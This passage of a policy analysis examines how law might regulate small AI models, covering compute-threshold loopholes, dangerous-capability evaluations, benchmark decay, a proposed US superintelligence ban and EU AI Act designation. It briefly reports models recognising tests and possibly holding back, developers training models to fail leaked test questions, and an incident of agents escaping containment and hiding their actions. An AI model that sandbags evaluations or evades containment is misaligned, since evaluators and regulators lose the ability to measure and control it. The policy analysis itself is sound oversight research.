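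Others doubt that either type has added much risk. Peppin and colleagues (2024) concluded in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that studies of AI and biological risk were often speculative or weak in method, and that the models and tools of the time posed no immediate danger. Hooker, a co-author, is also a leading critic of compute thresholds, so one can reject the thresholds without believing that small models are a catastrophic threat. The review predates many of the models discussed here, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still found substantial uncertainty about how much AI increases biological and chemical risk overall. Using a design from any model would also require a laboratory, materials and skill.

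In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Halstead suggests that specialised tools may pose a greater risk than chatbots and will probably need a separate policy. This view and the opposing one, which worries mainly about chatbots, partly concern different people. A chatbot helps novices most, whereas a design tool helps experts who want to do something that current science cannot. Experts with such aims are much rarer, but they are more likely to succeed.

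The performance gap between large and small general models can also close quickly. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an August 2025 test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological risk, a potentially catastrophic hazard. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model, and the best models came within five points of an estimate for human experts. The open model uses about 5 billion parameters per token, so it would have needed more than 300 trillion training tokens to reach the European compute threshold. The threshold would therefore have separated two models with almost identical scores. However, the test measures knowledge, which is only part of what an attack would require, and the leading models have advanced since.

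The evidence that small models can help people cause limited harm is fairly strong. The evidence that they could cause a catastrophe consists of expert ratings and tests of particular abilities. This evidence is a reason to examine some small models, especially biological ones, but it doesn't justify imposing duties designed for the largest models on every small one.

### Four ways to need less training compute

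Some models fall below a threshold because their developers reused earlier work or moved compute to a stage that the law does not count. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, analyse four such routes and propose a legal remedy for each:

- **Fine-tuning.** The developer continues training an existing model, perhaps for so long that it amounts to a new training run.
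- **Reuse.** The developer trains a new model with the help of an old one. The best-known form is distillation, with the old model as "teacher" and the new one as "student".
- **Expansion.** The developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and trains the result, which learns faster than a model of the same size built from nothing.
- **Heavier use at run time.** The developer spends more compute on each answer.

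| Route | Estimated effect | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 14.4% more compute brings a measurable improvement | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
| Reuse | Up to about 10 times less training compute | Cover any model whose teacher is above the threshold, or use a threshold ten times lower |
| Expansion | 20% to 76% less training compute | Use a threshold two to five times lower |
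| Heavier use at run time | About 100 times less training compute, for 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer | Add the equivalent training compute to the total |

The figure for fine-tuning comes from a scaling law, in which a model's loss falls in proportion to training compute raised to the power −0.15. In the data behind that law, loss varied by about 1% from chance alone, so Pistillo and Villalobos look for an improvement of 2%, which is unlikely to be an accident. The extra compute needed is

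0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4%, which they round up to 15%. The margin exempts ordinary fine-tuning, which uses far less compute and is too common to track. Hugging Face alone listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or otherwise modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024.

The figure for reuse is less certain. In one experiment, distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. For another distilled model, MiniMA, the saving was 50-fold. A law might lower the American threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP for distilled models. With a 2.5-fold saving, this threshold would cover models no more capable than an ordinary one trained with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With a 50-fold saving, it would miss a distilled model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP that matches an ordinary one trained with 10²⁶. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that most of the experiments behind these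 estimates were not designed to measure savings.

A rule that covers every model distilled from a covered model avoids estimating how much compute distillation saved, but it can be badly overinclusive. For example, it would cover a small model that had learned translation from a large one and could do little else. The rule could also be hard to apply, because a developer that distils another company's model may not know how much compute was used to train it.

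The remedy for run-time compute would be the hardest to enforce. *Beyond Training* found that no existing regime imposes a duty based on that compute, and that much of it depends on what users do after release. In mathematics and programming, it can reduce the training compute needed by a factor of up to 1,000 to 10,000, so a regulator might have to watch models trained with as little as 10²² or 10²³ FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos counted hundreds of models above 10²³ FLOP in 2024. They add that high costs per answer may discourage developers from relying on run-time compute.

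### Rules for modified and distilled models

Under SB 1047, by contrast, fine-tuning a covered model produced a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. That compute minimum was 30% of the original training compute for a model that had just crossed the main threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but only 3% for a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, well below the 15% at which Pistillo and Villalobos expect a measurable improvement.

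Pistillo and Villalobos also identify a gap in the bill, whose fine-tuning provision applied only if the original model was already covered. A developer could have trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, fine-tuned it with another 5 × 10²⁵, and apparently stayed outside the law despite using 1.4 × 10²⁶ in total. California's later statute, SB 53, counts fine-tuning and other subsequent training toward the total, as the AI Act does.

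The European Commission's guidelines set an indicative threshold for companies that modify someone else's general-purpose model. A company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used for the original training. If the original took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is about 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By the scaling law above, adding a third to a model's compute reduces its loss by about 4%, roughly twice the improvement that Pistillo and Villalobos wanted to catch.

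Rules based on a share of compute work better for general improvements than for dangerous specialisation. Pistillo and Villalobos mention a method that greatly improved some abilities with only 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. Epoch AI warns that someone could restore a biological model's missing knowledge of pathogens, and the fine-tuning needed might also be brief. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without anyone using close to 15% of the original compute, let alone a third.

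The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, also covered a model distilled from a covered one if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that modelled it on SB 53, which has no distillation clause.

Falling compute prices would soon have weakened the clause, as they weaken the $100 million floors. If a student model used a tenth of the compute to match a teacher trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, training the student would have cost about $7 million at the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler gave. At the rate of price decline they cite, the same run would have fallen below the $5 million floor a little over a year later.

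European law counts part of the compute used in distillation. A recital of the AI Act includes the generation of synthetic data in the total, so running a teacher model to produce training text should count towards the student model's figure. This usually adds little. If a teacher with 100 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens, it uses about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 2% of the European threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos found nothing in the Act that would add the compute used to train the teacher.

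A threshold can still give a regulator some warning about distilled models. If the teacher is above the figure, its developer must test it, and the results suggest what a good student might be able to do. The regulator gets no such warning if the teacher is also below the figure, and may get none if the developer never releases a large teacher and sells only the student. Detecting such a teacher would depend on how thoroughly officials check for unreleased models.

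### When developers aim below the figure

A lawmaker who wants to control something hard to measure, such as danger, may write the law in terms of something easier to measure, such as compute. Developers may then follow the law to the letter without serving its purpose. Legal scholars call this the governance misspecification problem. The mismatch can exist from the start, as with biological models, or develop later as methods change and developers respond to the law.

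Adding a rule to close each gap makes the law more accurate but harder to use. A threshold with one figure for ordinary models, another for distilled ones and a third for expanded ones starts to resemble Diver's tables for pilots. It also raises questions that the simple rule avoided, such as whether the adjustments combine when a developer distils a model, expands it and then fine-tunes it. If they do, a tenfold reduction for distillation and a further halving for expansion would lower the American figure to 5 × 10²⁴.

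Firms in other fields have responded strongly to size thresholds. In France, a company that reaches 50 employees takes on extra duties, including a works council and profit-sharing. The economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found that manufacturing firms with 49 employees outnumbered those with 50 by more than two to one. Economists call this bunching. Some of the firms may have under-reported their staff instead of hiring fewer people. AI developers could also under-report their compute, since regulators rely on developers' own reports.

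Bunching is harder to detect among AI models because developers often keep their training compute secret. Many also distil models to make them cheaper to run, so a model just below the figure is not evidence of evasion. The consequences could also be worse than in France, because a firm that stops at 49 employees is still small, whereas a distilled model just below 10²⁵ FLOP may be as capable as an ordinary one trained with ten times as much compute.

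## Can tests of dangerous capabilities serve as the trigger?

A law could regulate models based on what they can do rather than how much compute was used to train them. The same duties would then apply to a distilled model just below a compute threshold as to a larger model with the same abilities, and they could also apply to a specialised model trained with little compute. Capability evaluations are a closer measure of the hazard than size is, although the harm still depends on who uses the model and what defences they meet.

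### How an evaluation works

The evaluator first has to define the harm, because "biological risk" is too broad to test. A more usable definition specifies a person, an action and an outcome, such as a beginner using the model to complete a step in pathogen production that would normally take years of training.

Nobody can safely test whether a model helps people start an epidemic, so evaluators choose tasks that require similar knowledge or skill. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices with computer-based biology problems. They used eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity and gave participants up to 13 hours for the most involved ones.

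The evaluator also tries to draw out the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. The evaluator may give the model software tools, let it reason for longer or attempt a task many times, or fine-tune it on similar tasks, all of which a determined attacker could also do.

The result then needs to be compared with a baseline, because a model adds little danger if a search engine would help just as much. Zhang and colleagues compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. Those with the models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four task sets for which expert scores were available.

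Finally, a law would need a pass mark, although the trial, as research, did not. If the law covered any model that made novices at least twice as accurate, this result would clearly qualify, because even the bottom of the interval is above two. If the mark were three, the best estimate would be above it and the bottom of the interval below it, so the law would have to specify which one counts. Using the best estimate would miss fewer dangerous models but cover more harmless ones.

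A ratio also doesn't show how well people performed. Novices who improve from 2% to 8% accuracy and novices who improve from 20% to 80% both become four times as accurate, but only the second group can do the work reliably. A law might therefore need two thresholds, one for the improvement and one for the accuracy reached.

Zhang and colleagues studied several models together, whereas a legal trigger would need a result for each model. Testing each model separately becomes expensive as the test gets more realistic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial held in a laboratory instead of on a computer. The researchers randomly assigned novices to use either language models or only the internet, and set them five practical tasks from reverse genetics, a way of studying organisms by altering their genes. The trial took eight weeks and 39 sessions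 of four hours each, so a regulator could not repeat it for hundreds of models a year.

### What triggers the test?

A law might require an evaluation of any model that can give a novice serious help with a weapon. The developer would then need to run the evaluation to find out whether the law required it. To avoid this circularity, the trigger must be a fact about the model that people can observe before anyone tests it.

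Testing every model would also avoid this problem, but even at $5,000 per model, testing the 80,000 modified Llama models on Hugging Face would have cost $400 million. Almost all of that would have been spent on models whose developers had made only minor changes.

A compute threshold can determine which models must be tested, but small models below it would then escape testing even if they had dangerous capabilities, which is the problem the evaluation was supposed to solve. Regulators could use other observable facts to select small models for testing. One is a model's intended use, which RAND used to choose biological tools to assess. Another is the training data, which a developer knows before training begins.

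A law could also require developers to run a short automated test before release and report the score. This leaves less room for self-serving judgement than asking them whether their model is dangerous, although it relies on them to run the test honestly. If anyone can download a model, a regulator can run the test without the developer's help. By then it is too late to recall the copies, but the regulator could still use the result to see which developers' next models deserve attention.

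The law can use test results from one model to set a developer's duties for the next. This partly answers the objection that testing a finished model comes too late to require precautions during training. If a model scores close to the threshold, the law could require its developer to secure its systems before training a more capable model. The approach fails when a developer's first model is dangerous, which is more likely for a small company than for a large one with a series of earlier models.

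Evaluators now mostly use their own judgement to decide which models to test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside assessors choose systems partly by expected risk and partly by what they would learn. Developers also have to agree to the testing. As of January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing arrangements with outside evaluators, while developers of downloadable models, such as Meta and Mistral, had been less consistent. Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese model that outsiders had tested before release. Voluntary testing therefore leaves out many of the models that a compute threshold would also miss.

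A single test result may soon go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as companies change the model or the software around it. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and reassess after a major release or a serious incident. This is harder for a model that anyone can download, because many people can modify it without having to tell the original developer.

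### When a weak test misses a dangerous model

An evaluator who sees a model complete a dangerous task knows that the model can do it. A failure is harder to interpret, because someone else might get the model to succeed with better instructions, more attempts or better tools. A model that succeeds once in 20 attempts will usually fail if the evaluator tries only once.

In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, the models working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, so the novices were not getting the best results the models could produce. The right test for a regulator depends on whose misuse the law is meant to prevent, because measuring only what novices achieve would underestimate what a more skilful user could do, and testing only the model alone would overestimate the danger from novices.

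A law can reduce false negatives by setting minimum conditions for the test, including how many attempts the model gets, which tools it can use and whether evaluators must fine-tune it. It can also set the threshold below the level that causes concern. If regulators worry about models that make novices four times as accurate, they could apply the duty to models that make them twice as accurate, to allow for abilities the test did not bring out. However, more harmless models will then fall under the duty.

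Newer models also recognise tests more often, as Anthropic and OpenAI reported in their November 2026 system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. A model that recognises a test could hold back, so a low score would not prove that it lacked the ability. Evaluators can make hidden abilities more likely to appear by making tests look more like ordinary use or fine-tuning the model to do well on similar tasks, but neither method can rule out every false negative.

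The developer's incentives make this worse. A developer that would face new duties if its model scored high on a test of dangerous capabilities has a reason to want a low score. It may give the evaluators little time or withhold its best tools. Outside evaluators are in a weak position to object. Brundage and colleagues explain that future access depends on staying on good terms with the developer, which may discourage damaging findings. In other industries, they note, mandatory audits, standard contracts and regulatory oversight partly protect auditors from such pressure. A legal duty to test could include the same protections.

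### Tests wear out

Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a score at the end. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a simple model of how benchmarks lose their value:

score = true ability + bias + (noise ÷ validity)

Validity here means how well the questions distinguish one model from another. If validity halves, the random part of the score doubles. The bias term covers predictable errors, such as a high score from a model that has memorised the answers.

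In this model, a question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best current models. As models improve, they answer the easier questions correctly every time, so those questions no longer distinguish the leading models from one another. This is called saturation. Esposito and Zhang give the example of SuperGLUE, a set of language tests on which models surpassed human performance within 18 months of its introduction.

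Questions also become less useful when they become public. Esposito and Zhang rate each question's exposure from zero to one and reduce its usefulness in proportion, so a question with an exposure of 0.8 is a fifth as useful as an identical question that nobody has seen.

Saturation is less of a problem for a legal trigger than for a ranking of the best models, because a trigger only has to identify which models are above the pass mark. If the mark corresponds to a fixed level of danger, a test can still sort small models accurately after every leading model has passed it. Saturation becomes a serious problem when the questions are easier than the harmful activity. If a model answers every textbook question about viruses correctly, more textbook questions will not show whether it could help someone in a laboratory.

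Leaked test questions can cause the law to cover a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. If the answers accidentally get into a small model's training data, the model may score well without having the underlying ability. A developer that wants to avoid regulation could also use the leaked questions to train its model to answer them incorrectly.

Esposito and Zhang propose keeping the questions secret and replacing them regularly, while publishing the procedures for writing and scoring them. The trigger would then work like a driving test, in which candidates know the standard but not the route. This loses some of the predictability that makes rules attractive, since a developer cannot be sure how its model will score on unseen questions. Publishing retired questions for practice could reduce this uncertainty.

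New questions also get more expensive, because only a few experts can write ones that challenge the best models. Esposito and Zhang argue that the cost rises faster than the difficulty. They also say that a private company maintaining a benchmark will invest too little in it, because the company receives only part of the benchmark's value to society. They propose public or quasi-public funding. US Senator Josh Hawley proposed something similar in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that would have the Secretary of Energy set up a federal evaluation programme.

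Money may not be enough if models improve too quickly. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that using AI in AI research could speed up progress until it outpaces the ability to measure what models can do. A statute that names one benchmark would be especially vulnerable. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers be able to change both a threshold's value and the metric behind it.

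### Testing a model that designs proteins

An evaluator can test a chatbot by asking it questions, or by comparing how well its users do with how well people with a search engine do. Neither test works for a model that designs proteins. Such a model takes in something like a desired shape or function and produces candidate sequences, so it cannot answer questions. Novices would not know what to do with the sequences, so a test with novices would find little danger even in a powerful tool.

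The same five steps apply, but almost every detail changes. The person of concern is an expert, and the baseline is what that expert could do with older design software. The tasks could be to design harmless proteins that are about as hard to design as dangerous ones. Elicitation would mean generating many designs and selecting the most promising. The pass mark might be based on the share of these designs that work when a laboratory makes them. If one design in 100 worked with the old software and ten in 100 with the new model, an expert would need a tenth as many attempts to get a working protein.

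Laboratory work makes testing slow, but some tests don't need it. If a model predicts how mutations affect a virus, evaluators can compare its predictions with published measurements that were not in its training data. They can also test the specialised model together with a general model that operates it, as Lee and colleagues did with AI agents, because a non-expert might use it that way.

Someone must still develop a separate test for each domain, and that fixed cost is hard to justify where there are only a few models, especially if they have no known route to serious harm. A few purpose-built tests would probably be worth the money in biology, which has more than a thousand tools, some of which could contribute to a catastrophe. Expert ratings, like those from RAND, are cheaper, but they rely on judgement instead of measurement.

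### Who pays for the tests, and who runs them?

A test costs about the same whether the developer is large or small. A $1 million test would add 1% to the cost of a $100 million training run but use up a fifth of the assets of a company worth $5 million. Brundage and colleagues warn that small start-ups unable to undergo even a basic audit might decide not to launch their products.

The state could pay for the tests instead, or charge large developers a levy that funds tests for everyone. Brundage and colleagues mention an industry levy as one way to make auditors more independent, because developers would no longer choose and pay their own. They think even a small levy might support many more auditors. A cheap screening test could come first, so that most small developers would not have to pay for the full one. Technically knowledgeable regulators could also quickly exempt models that are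 obviously harmless.

Exempting every small developer from testing would be simpler, but small developers are the least able to pay for the harm they cause. If a start-up's model could help cause an epidemic, it should still be tested, with a subsidy if the start-up can't afford the test.

Evaluators are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised organisations employed only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of leading models. METR, a non-profit evaluator, had between 21 and 50 staff, and the UK's AISI had more than 100 technical staff. If 300 evaluators worked in teams of ten and each evaluation took a month, they could complete 360 a year. That might be enough for the largest general models, but not for thousands of smaller ones. Few of these evaluators would know how to test a protein model.

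A law that suddenly required many more tests could lower their quality. Brundage and colleagues warn that high demand may encourage auditors to "churn out" poor work, and they recommend accrediting auditors and having a separate body inspect them. A legislature could begin by requiring tests for the models most likely to be dangerous, then extend the requirement to other models as more evaluators become available.

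### A ban based on dangerous traits

A legislature can also write a capability trigger without specifying any test. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, shows how much such a trigger might cover. The bill would prohibit artificial superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary of the bill, defines the term in two ways. One is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other is a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

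The bill goes further by banning systems that show an early sign of superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill defines a "precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, lists six, and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get round restrictions in order to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacities to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

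Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that these traits would make today's leading models illegal. Its best evidence is the sponsors' press release, which said that current models can already hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* partly supports this. It reports that by August 2026, AI systems were doing 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. But AISI notes that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. So some systems can already automate AI research if "automate" means doing a substantial part of the work, but none can yet if it means doing all of it without people.

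The sponsors may not see covering the leading models as a mistake, because they think these models are dangerous. Their bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders' announcement cited an incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked Hugging Face and tried to hide what they were doing.

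The other traits are harder to defend, because they could apply to systems that almost nobody considers dangerous. A small chatbot that bluffs well in a card game can deceive humans. A spam filter that retrains itself on new messages arguably modifies its own functions. The weapons trait could cover specialised models that a compute threshold misses, but it could also cover a drug-discovery model, which may be able to design toxic molecules as well as medicines. If the traits as described are read literally, the bill could make it illegal for a university to possess such a model. The sponsors probably do not intend this, since Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs.

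Much of the bill's breadth comes from steps missing from the evaluation. The traits name abilities but, apart from the word "greatly", barely indicate how much ability is enough, and "uplift" means little without a baseline. Developers would have to guess what a court would decide, and a wrong guess could bring severe penalties. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that these include up to 20 years in prison in some cases, and Reason notes that they extend to reckless violations. Such vagueness is worse in a prohibition than in a licensing scheme, for the reason Diver gave, and it could lead cautious developers to abandon harmless models. The bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, but a later bill could reuse its list of traits.

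Adding a number would help, but people could still disagree about whether a system had reached it. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company reaches it when two conditions hold. Overall capabilities must be advancing, or be about to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI doing the research, not from more chips.

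In early November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR then published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to the study, interpreted the estimate as showing that Anthropic had already met the threshold. Anthropic and Cotra could disagree about whether well-specified tasks represent overall capabilities, or about which earlier period to use for comparison. A regulator would have to settle both questions using data that mostly belongs to the developer.

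### Definitions relative to the state of the art

Another kind of capability trigger compares a model with other models. Brundage and colleagues define a "frontier" system as a general-purpose one whose performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The Forum also accepts tests of high-risk capabilities as a basis for comparison.

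Under these definitions, regulators don't have to decide how much ability is dangerous. The definitions also handle distilled models better than a compute threshold does. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which nearly matched the company's best closed model on laboratory knowledge, would probably have qualified under either definition.

But a relative definition moves with the leading models, as a relative compute threshold does. Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 60 last year and is 80 now. A model that scores 70 is within a year of the best, so the law covers it. Next year the cutoff will rise from 60 to 80, and the law will no longer cover the model, although it can do everything it could before. If any model that scores 65 can help someone make a weapon, the trigger will miss a growing number of dangerous models.

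If progress slows, very few systems might qualify, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. If the best score had risen only from 80 to 82, for example, the law would cover only models that scored at least 80. They also accept that a single time limit is crude, and that compute or revenue thresholds are easier for regulators to administer and for companies to predict. They still prefer to define the frontier by performance, at least for research and policy discussion, because it keeps attention on what systems can do.

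Both definitions are limited to general-purpose models. Brundage and colleagues point out that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area while scoring poorly on general benchmarks. They suggest one threshold for general capability and others for specific areas of risk, with crossing any one of them enough to trigger an audit. A protein-design model could then trigger an audit through a biological test even if it could not generate text. A legislature that adopted this approach would need to define each area of risk in advance, fund a suitable test for it and decide which models must take it.

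## What happens when a regulator decides case by case?

A legislature can let a regulator decide about each model instead of setting a compute threshold or a test. The EU's AI Act does this for general-purpose models below its compute threshold. As of early December 2026, the European Commission is not confirmed to have used this power, so the evidence on how it might work comes from the Act's text and from similar decisions about an operating system and an insurance company.

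### How the Commission can designate a small model

The European Commission's *Article 51* (consolidated text as of July 2026) gives two grounds for classifying a general-purpose model as a systemic risk. The first is that the model has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when a model is above its compute threshold. The second is that the Commission decides the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

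Because compute creates only a presumption, a small model could also qualify on the first ground through benchmarks or other technical evidence. Under *Article 52*, its provider would then have to notify the Commission within two weeks, as the provider of a large model must. A small developer would therefore have to conclude that its own model rivals the best in the world and report it. If the developer does not notify the Commission, the Commission may still designate the model if it learns of it some other way.

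On the second ground, the provider does not have to come forward. The process would run roughly as follows:

1. The Commission notices the model itself or receives an alert from its scientific panel.
2. It can demand documents from the provider and test the model.
3. It assesses the model against the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act.
4. If it designates the model, the provider takes on the same duties as the provider of a model above the threshold.
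5. After six months, the provider may ask the Commission to reassess the designation.

The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts for the panel. According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, they may send an alert if they suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions in Article 51. They must give their reasons and name a contact at the provider. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), a copy of the implementing rules, an alert also needs the support of a simple majority of the panel, which is at least 31 of the 60 members.

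An alert does not oblige the Commission to designate the model, and neither article sets a deadline for deciding. The European Union's July 2026 amendments to the Act set a deadline for a different task. If a national authority asks the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, to investigate certain AI systems, the Office must say within four months whether it will act. The amendments left Articles 51, 52 and 90 and Annex XIII unchanged.

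### Equivalent to what?

The first three criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, a law firm's copy of the annex, mostly measure size, so a small model will usually score low on them. The other criteria are more useful for identifying small models to designate, particularly the model's inputs and outputs, such as biological sequences, and the tools it can use. The annex also includes a rule that presumes a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

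The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, calls for an "overall assessment" of these criteria but gives no method for weighing them. Suppose a model has 8 billion parameters, 5,000 users and mediocre general scores, but does as well as the best models on a test of practical virology. Two conscientious officials could read the annex correctly and still reach opposite decisions about this model.

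The Act is also unclear about how capable a small model must be to qualify. Article 51 compares it with "high impact capabilities", which the recital defines in terms of the most advanced models. But when the recital describes designation, it compares the small model with models "captured by the set threshold". Those two groups were almost the same when the EU adopted the Act in 2024, but a model that only just crossed the threshold in 2023 is now far behind the most advanced models. A small model that equals that older model would qualify under the recital's description of designation but not under Article 51.

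If the leading models were far better at everything, the first reading would exclude a model that could help someone make a weapon. The second could make many ordinary small models eligible, since developers now reach the abilities of 2023's models with much less compute. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it, so the first reading is probably safer for the Commission to rely on.

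A model with unremarkable abilities could also qualify through its reach, under the criterion of equivalent impact. This might cover a chatbot that a hundred million people rely on, but it is less likely to cover a dangerous model that only a few specialists have downloaded.

### Rebuttal and reassessment

When a provider can object depends on why the Act covers its model. If the model is above the compute threshold, the provider has to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. If the model is below the threshold, the Commission has to make the case for coverage, but once it has designated the model, the burden shifts to the provider. To request a reassessment, the provider must wait six months and give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The Commission only has to take the request into account. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation,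 the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

The requirement for new reasons stops a provider from making the same argument repeatedly, but it also prevents reassessment from correcting some mistakes. If the Commission misread a test result and the provider knew this at the time, the error doesn't count as a new reason. The provider must instead sue in the EU's General Court within about two months of learning of the decision. A small developer that waits for its first chance at reassessment will have missed that deadline.

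Progress in other models could count as a new reason to reconsider a designation. The European Commission has described systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models "at any given point in time" or from others with an equivalent impact. If the leading models improve greatly in the six months after a designation, the provider can argue that its model no longer compares with them, even though the model might be just as useful to a criminal as before. The Commission would then have to argue that the model's impact was still equivalent, or lift the designation.

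### Dangerous models that the power cannot reach

The European Commission can designate only general-purpose models, which Article 3(63) of the Act defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A model that produces only protein sequences would fail the indicative test in the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), however much compute its training used, because it does not generate language, images or video.

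The test is indicative, so the Commission could still argue that a biological model is general. Some of these models can predict the effects of mutations, design new sequences and classify existing ones. But a court might well regard these as variations on one task, and a model that does only one of them would be even harder to call general.

The limit depends on a model's breadth, not its danger. RAND's red-rated tool for predicting which mutations help a virus evade immunity would not be covered if it could do nothing else. A chatbot with a weaker form of this ability could be covered because it can also write poems and summarise contracts. If a developer combined the two into one model, the Commission could designate that model and cite the annex's reference to biological sequences among its reasons.

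The Commission could also designate a general-purpose model that operates a specialised one, since access to tools is among the criteria. The general-purpose model's provider would then have to assess how dangerous the two models are together. But regulating that general-purpose model would not stop anyone who has downloaded the specialised one from connecting it to a different agent.

Other parts of the Act do not close this gap. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A protein model could in principle be part of a high-risk system, but the Act's eight areas of high-risk use, which include employment, policing and critical infrastructure, do not include laboratory biology. The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research,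 which may include many biological models from universities.

The Commission could not remove the restriction to general-purpose models by itself, because the restriction is in the Act and only new legislation can change it. The legislature did not change it when it amended the Act in 2026. The Commission can amend the criteria in Annex XIII through a delegated act, which would let it add a benchmark for dangerous biological knowledge. A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the national governments object within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

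### How many models could the AI Office examine?

The Commission's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Even if all of them worked on evaluations in teams of six, and each evaluation took three months, they could complete only 24 a year.

The forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* implies that an average of about 37 more models will cross the European threshold each year between April 2025 and the end of 2028. The Act requires providers to test these models, so the Commission does not have to test them all itself. But if the unit checked each provider's work even once, it would have no time left for models below the threshold. If it checked only half of the new large models, it would have time for about five smaller ones a year.

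The AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described domestic criticism of the slow pace of enforcement and of its resourcing.

The European Union's amendments require that the Office receive "adequate resources", and their preamble calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. They don't specify how many, and the requirement is subject to the normal budget process. The amendments also add to the Office's work by giving it sole responsibility for many AI systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model, and for AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

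A small unit can still use discretion well if others do the searching. The 60 panel members could watch new releases in their own fields, and outside researchers could bring them evidence.

### Apple's iPadOS

The Commission has already used a similar power under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that places extra duties on the largest technology companies, known as gatekeepers. The law presumes that a service is an important gateway between businesses and consumers if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU, and its owner is large enough. After a market investigation, the Commission can also designate a service that falls below these figures.

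In September 2023 the European Commission designated Apple's iPhone operating system, iOS, and opened an investigation into iPadOS, the tablet version, which had too few users to meet the threshold. It designated iPadOS on 29 April 2024, after almost eight months. Apple then had six months to comply, so the deadline came nearly 14 months after the investigation began.

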